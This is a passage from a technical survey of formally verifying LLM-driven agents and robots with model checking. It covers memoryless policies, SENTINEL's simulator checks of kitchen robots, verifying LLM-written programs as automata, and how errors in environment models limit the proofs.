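For that combination, the result is exact and covers every run in the modelled environment, including every possible slip on the ice. It also covers only one choice of random seed, which Gross and colleagues fixed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. An agent that samples its actions would need the chain

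$$P(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\; \text{Tr}(s, a)(s'),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it selects $a$, and $\text{Tr}(s, a)(s')$ is the probability that $a$ then leads to $s'$. Suppose the agent answers "right" with probability 0.9, which is safe, and "down" with probability 0.1, which leads into the water a third of the time. The true risk at this step is about 3.3%, but a check with a fixed seed gives either 0 or 33%. Gross and colleagues couldn't build the sampled version because the software they used to run the models didn't provide token probabilities.

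### Why the agent must not remember

The tool queries the language model once per state, so the model has to give the same answer every time the agent is in that state. Such a policy is called memoryless. Most language-model agents aren't memoryless, because their prompts include earlier observations and actions.

Suppose a robot searches for a tool from a corridor with two doors. The left room is safe and the right room contains a hazard. The robot first goes left, finds nothing and returns. Its prompt now includes the failed search, so it goes right. If the analyst's only states are "corridor", "left room" and "right room", the analysis tool queries the model in the corridor once, without any history, and gets the answer "left". The resulting chain alternates between the corridor and the left room forever, so Storm computes a probability of 0 that the robot reaches the hazard, even though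 the real robot reaches it on its second attempt.

The analyst can repair the model by adding what the agent remembers to the state, such as whether it has already searched the left room. If the agent remembers its whole history, the states form a growing tree again. If it remembers a limited amount, the number of states stays finite but can be large. On the frozen lake, an agent that remembers its last five positions has up to $16^5$ states, or about a million, although most are impossible because the agent moves at most one cell at a time.

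An agent doesn't need memory to perform well if the state already contains everything relevant. Gross notes in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) that memoryless policies can achieve the highest possible probability of reaching a goal in an MDP. An analyst who controls the agent's design can therefore give it the full state at each step and remove the history. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) also considers only memoryless, deterministic policies. A result about a memoryless version of an existing agent doesn't apply to the agent itself if it uses its history.

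### Checking robots in simulated kitchens

No one has a complete MDP of a kitchen. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, therefore check sampled runs in a simulator. They wrote general rules in temporal logic, such as "a dangerous appliance that is on must eventually be off", and filled in the objects present in each scene. SENTINEL then checks a language-model agent at three levels:

- **Interpretation.** The agent translates each rule from English into LTL. An algorithm checks whether its formula is logically equivalent to the correct one.
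- **Plan.** The agent breaks a household task into intermediate goals. SENTINEL checks five plans per task against the rules, for 91 long tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome.
- **Execution.** The agent acts in a more detailed simulator, AI2-THOR, with five trials in each of 211 scenes. SENTINEL merges the runs into a tree and checks it in computation tree logic (CTL), which adds "on every path" and "on some path" to the temporal operators.

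The table shows the results for five language models. The last two columns count only plans and runs that achieved the goal and broke no rule.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Successful and safe plans | Successful and safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
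| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop from plans to runs to unsafe details in the actions, such as coordinates, and to low-level controllers without safety checks. These may well be important, but the two columns also come from different simulators with different tasks, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of execution alone. Translating rules correctly didn't guarantee safe behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 translated the most rules correctly, but only 15% of its runs were successful and safe.

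The safety rate alone can mislead here too. Among the models that also received images, Gemma-3-27B had the highest share of safe runs (77.3%) and the lowest share of successful runs (30.5%).

Zhan and colleagues state that SENTINEL evaluates only the runs it has observed and proves nothing about the others. "On every path" means every path in the sampled tree, which is an under-approximation of the agent's possible behaviour. If an agent breaks a rule in 20% of its runs in a scene, five trials miss this with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Zhan and colleagues don't calculate confidence limits, because an agent's behaviour changes with the prompt, temperature and model version. An analyst who kept these fixed could use the sampling formulas from the fifth section.

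The experiment does show the advantage of clearly defined states. The simulator records whether the microwave is on and whether metal is inside it, so a program can detect a violation directly. When Zhan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to judge runs instead, it missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by misidentifying what was unsafe.

They also gave each kind of feedback to an agent, which could revise its actions up to three times. SENTINEL's counterexamples raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the judge's comments. In one scene, the agent had to heat food in a microwave that already contained a metal spoon. With SENTINEL's feedback, it removed the spoon on the second attempt, but with the judge's feedback it failed all three times. Outside the simulator, a robot would need a camera and another network to detect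 the spoon, which would reintroduce the labelling errors described in the third section.

### Turning a plan into an automaton

Some language models write a program for a robot before it moves. The program is much smaller than the model and has an exact meaning, so the analyst can check every way it might run. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) convert such programs into finite automata. Their algorithm parses the program, turns each "if", loop and command into a small automaton, and joins these automata. It then combines the result with a model of the robot's sensors in which any combination of readings can follow any other.

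In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote programs that make a wheeled robot turn right at a junction. The rule was

$$G(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow X\, \text{not drive}).$$

The same model, given the same request with different random seeds, produced two programs. One made the robot stop for a pedestrian and then drive on without checking again. The model checker found a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrives after the robot has stopped. The other program passed the check.

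A successful check therefore proves that one program follows the rule for every sequence of sensor readings, provided the conversion to an automaton is correct. It does not cover the next program the language model writes. This matters less if the robot runs only programs that have passed, because an unreliable model then causes more rejections rather than more violations. The proof also covers only what the sensors report, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, the robot can hit them without breaking the rule.

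Yang, Ward and colleagues also trained the model on 100 of its own programs that had passed. The share of new driving programs that met the rules rose to nearly 100%, and the share for tasks on two other robots rose by 30% on average. These figures are estimates from samples, with 20 programs per task for the other robots. One of the three training rules, as printed, forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign when there are no cars or pedestrians. This may be a misprint, but if the formula used in training was the same, training the model to meet it made the programs worse.

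To avoid checking long programs, they prove a theorem about running verified programs one after another, which requires that the step from one program to the next never creates a violation. This condition is enough for rules like the one above, which relate only neighbouring steps, but the theorem as printed covers all safety properties, and it is false in general. Suppose a robot must never touch salad after touching raw chicken. The first program handles chicken and then parks the robot. The second starts with the robot parked and then prepares a salad. Each program obeys the rule by itself, and the step between them is harmless, but together they break it. For the combined check to be sound, the analyst has to start checking the second program in the monitor state in which the first one ended.

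### When the model of the surroundings is wrong

The two left-turn controllers from *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, described in the fourth section, show how much can depend on the environment model. The original instructions were to wait for the green arrow, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. This controller broke only the rule against turning without a green arrow, apparently because the arrow could change while the car was waiting. After fine-tuning, the instructions were just to turn if the arrow is green and stop if it isn't, and they passed every check.

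One of the 15 rules forbids turning left while a car is coming from the left. The new controller never checks for cars, so it can satisfy this rule only if the traffic model has no state in which the arrow is green and a car is coming from the left. The proof therefore assumes that nobody runs a red light. The original instructions included a precaution against oncoming cars, which the fine-tuned version omits without failing any check.

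Yang, Ward and colleagues avoid this error by using a sensor model that allows every combination of readings, including a green arrow with a car approaching. But the model also allows impossible sequences, so its counterexamples may be spurious. An analyst can remove the sequences they believe are impossible, but any of those beliefs may be wrong.

If the environment model is probabilistic, small errors add up over a run. Suppose that in every state, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of at most $\eta$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The true system and the model can then be paired so that they take the same step with probability at least $1 - \eta$. They stay together for $L$ steps with probability at least $(1-\eta)^L$, so the probability of a violation within $L$ steps satisfies

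$$|p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{model}}| \leq 1 - (1-\eta)^L.$$

With an error of 1% per step, a result for 20 steps may be wrong by up to 18 percentage points. Computing the probability exactly in the model checker Storm does not remove this error, because Storm analyses the model rather than the real system.

An error of this kind affects some results more than others. In the Markov chain for the taxiing plane, the network never outputs "right" when the plane is on the left, presumably because this didn't happen in the sample of images. If it does happen in operation, the estimated abort rate is wrong. The proof that the monitored plane stays on the taxiway is unaffected because it covers every possible network output, but it still relies on the model of the plane's motion.
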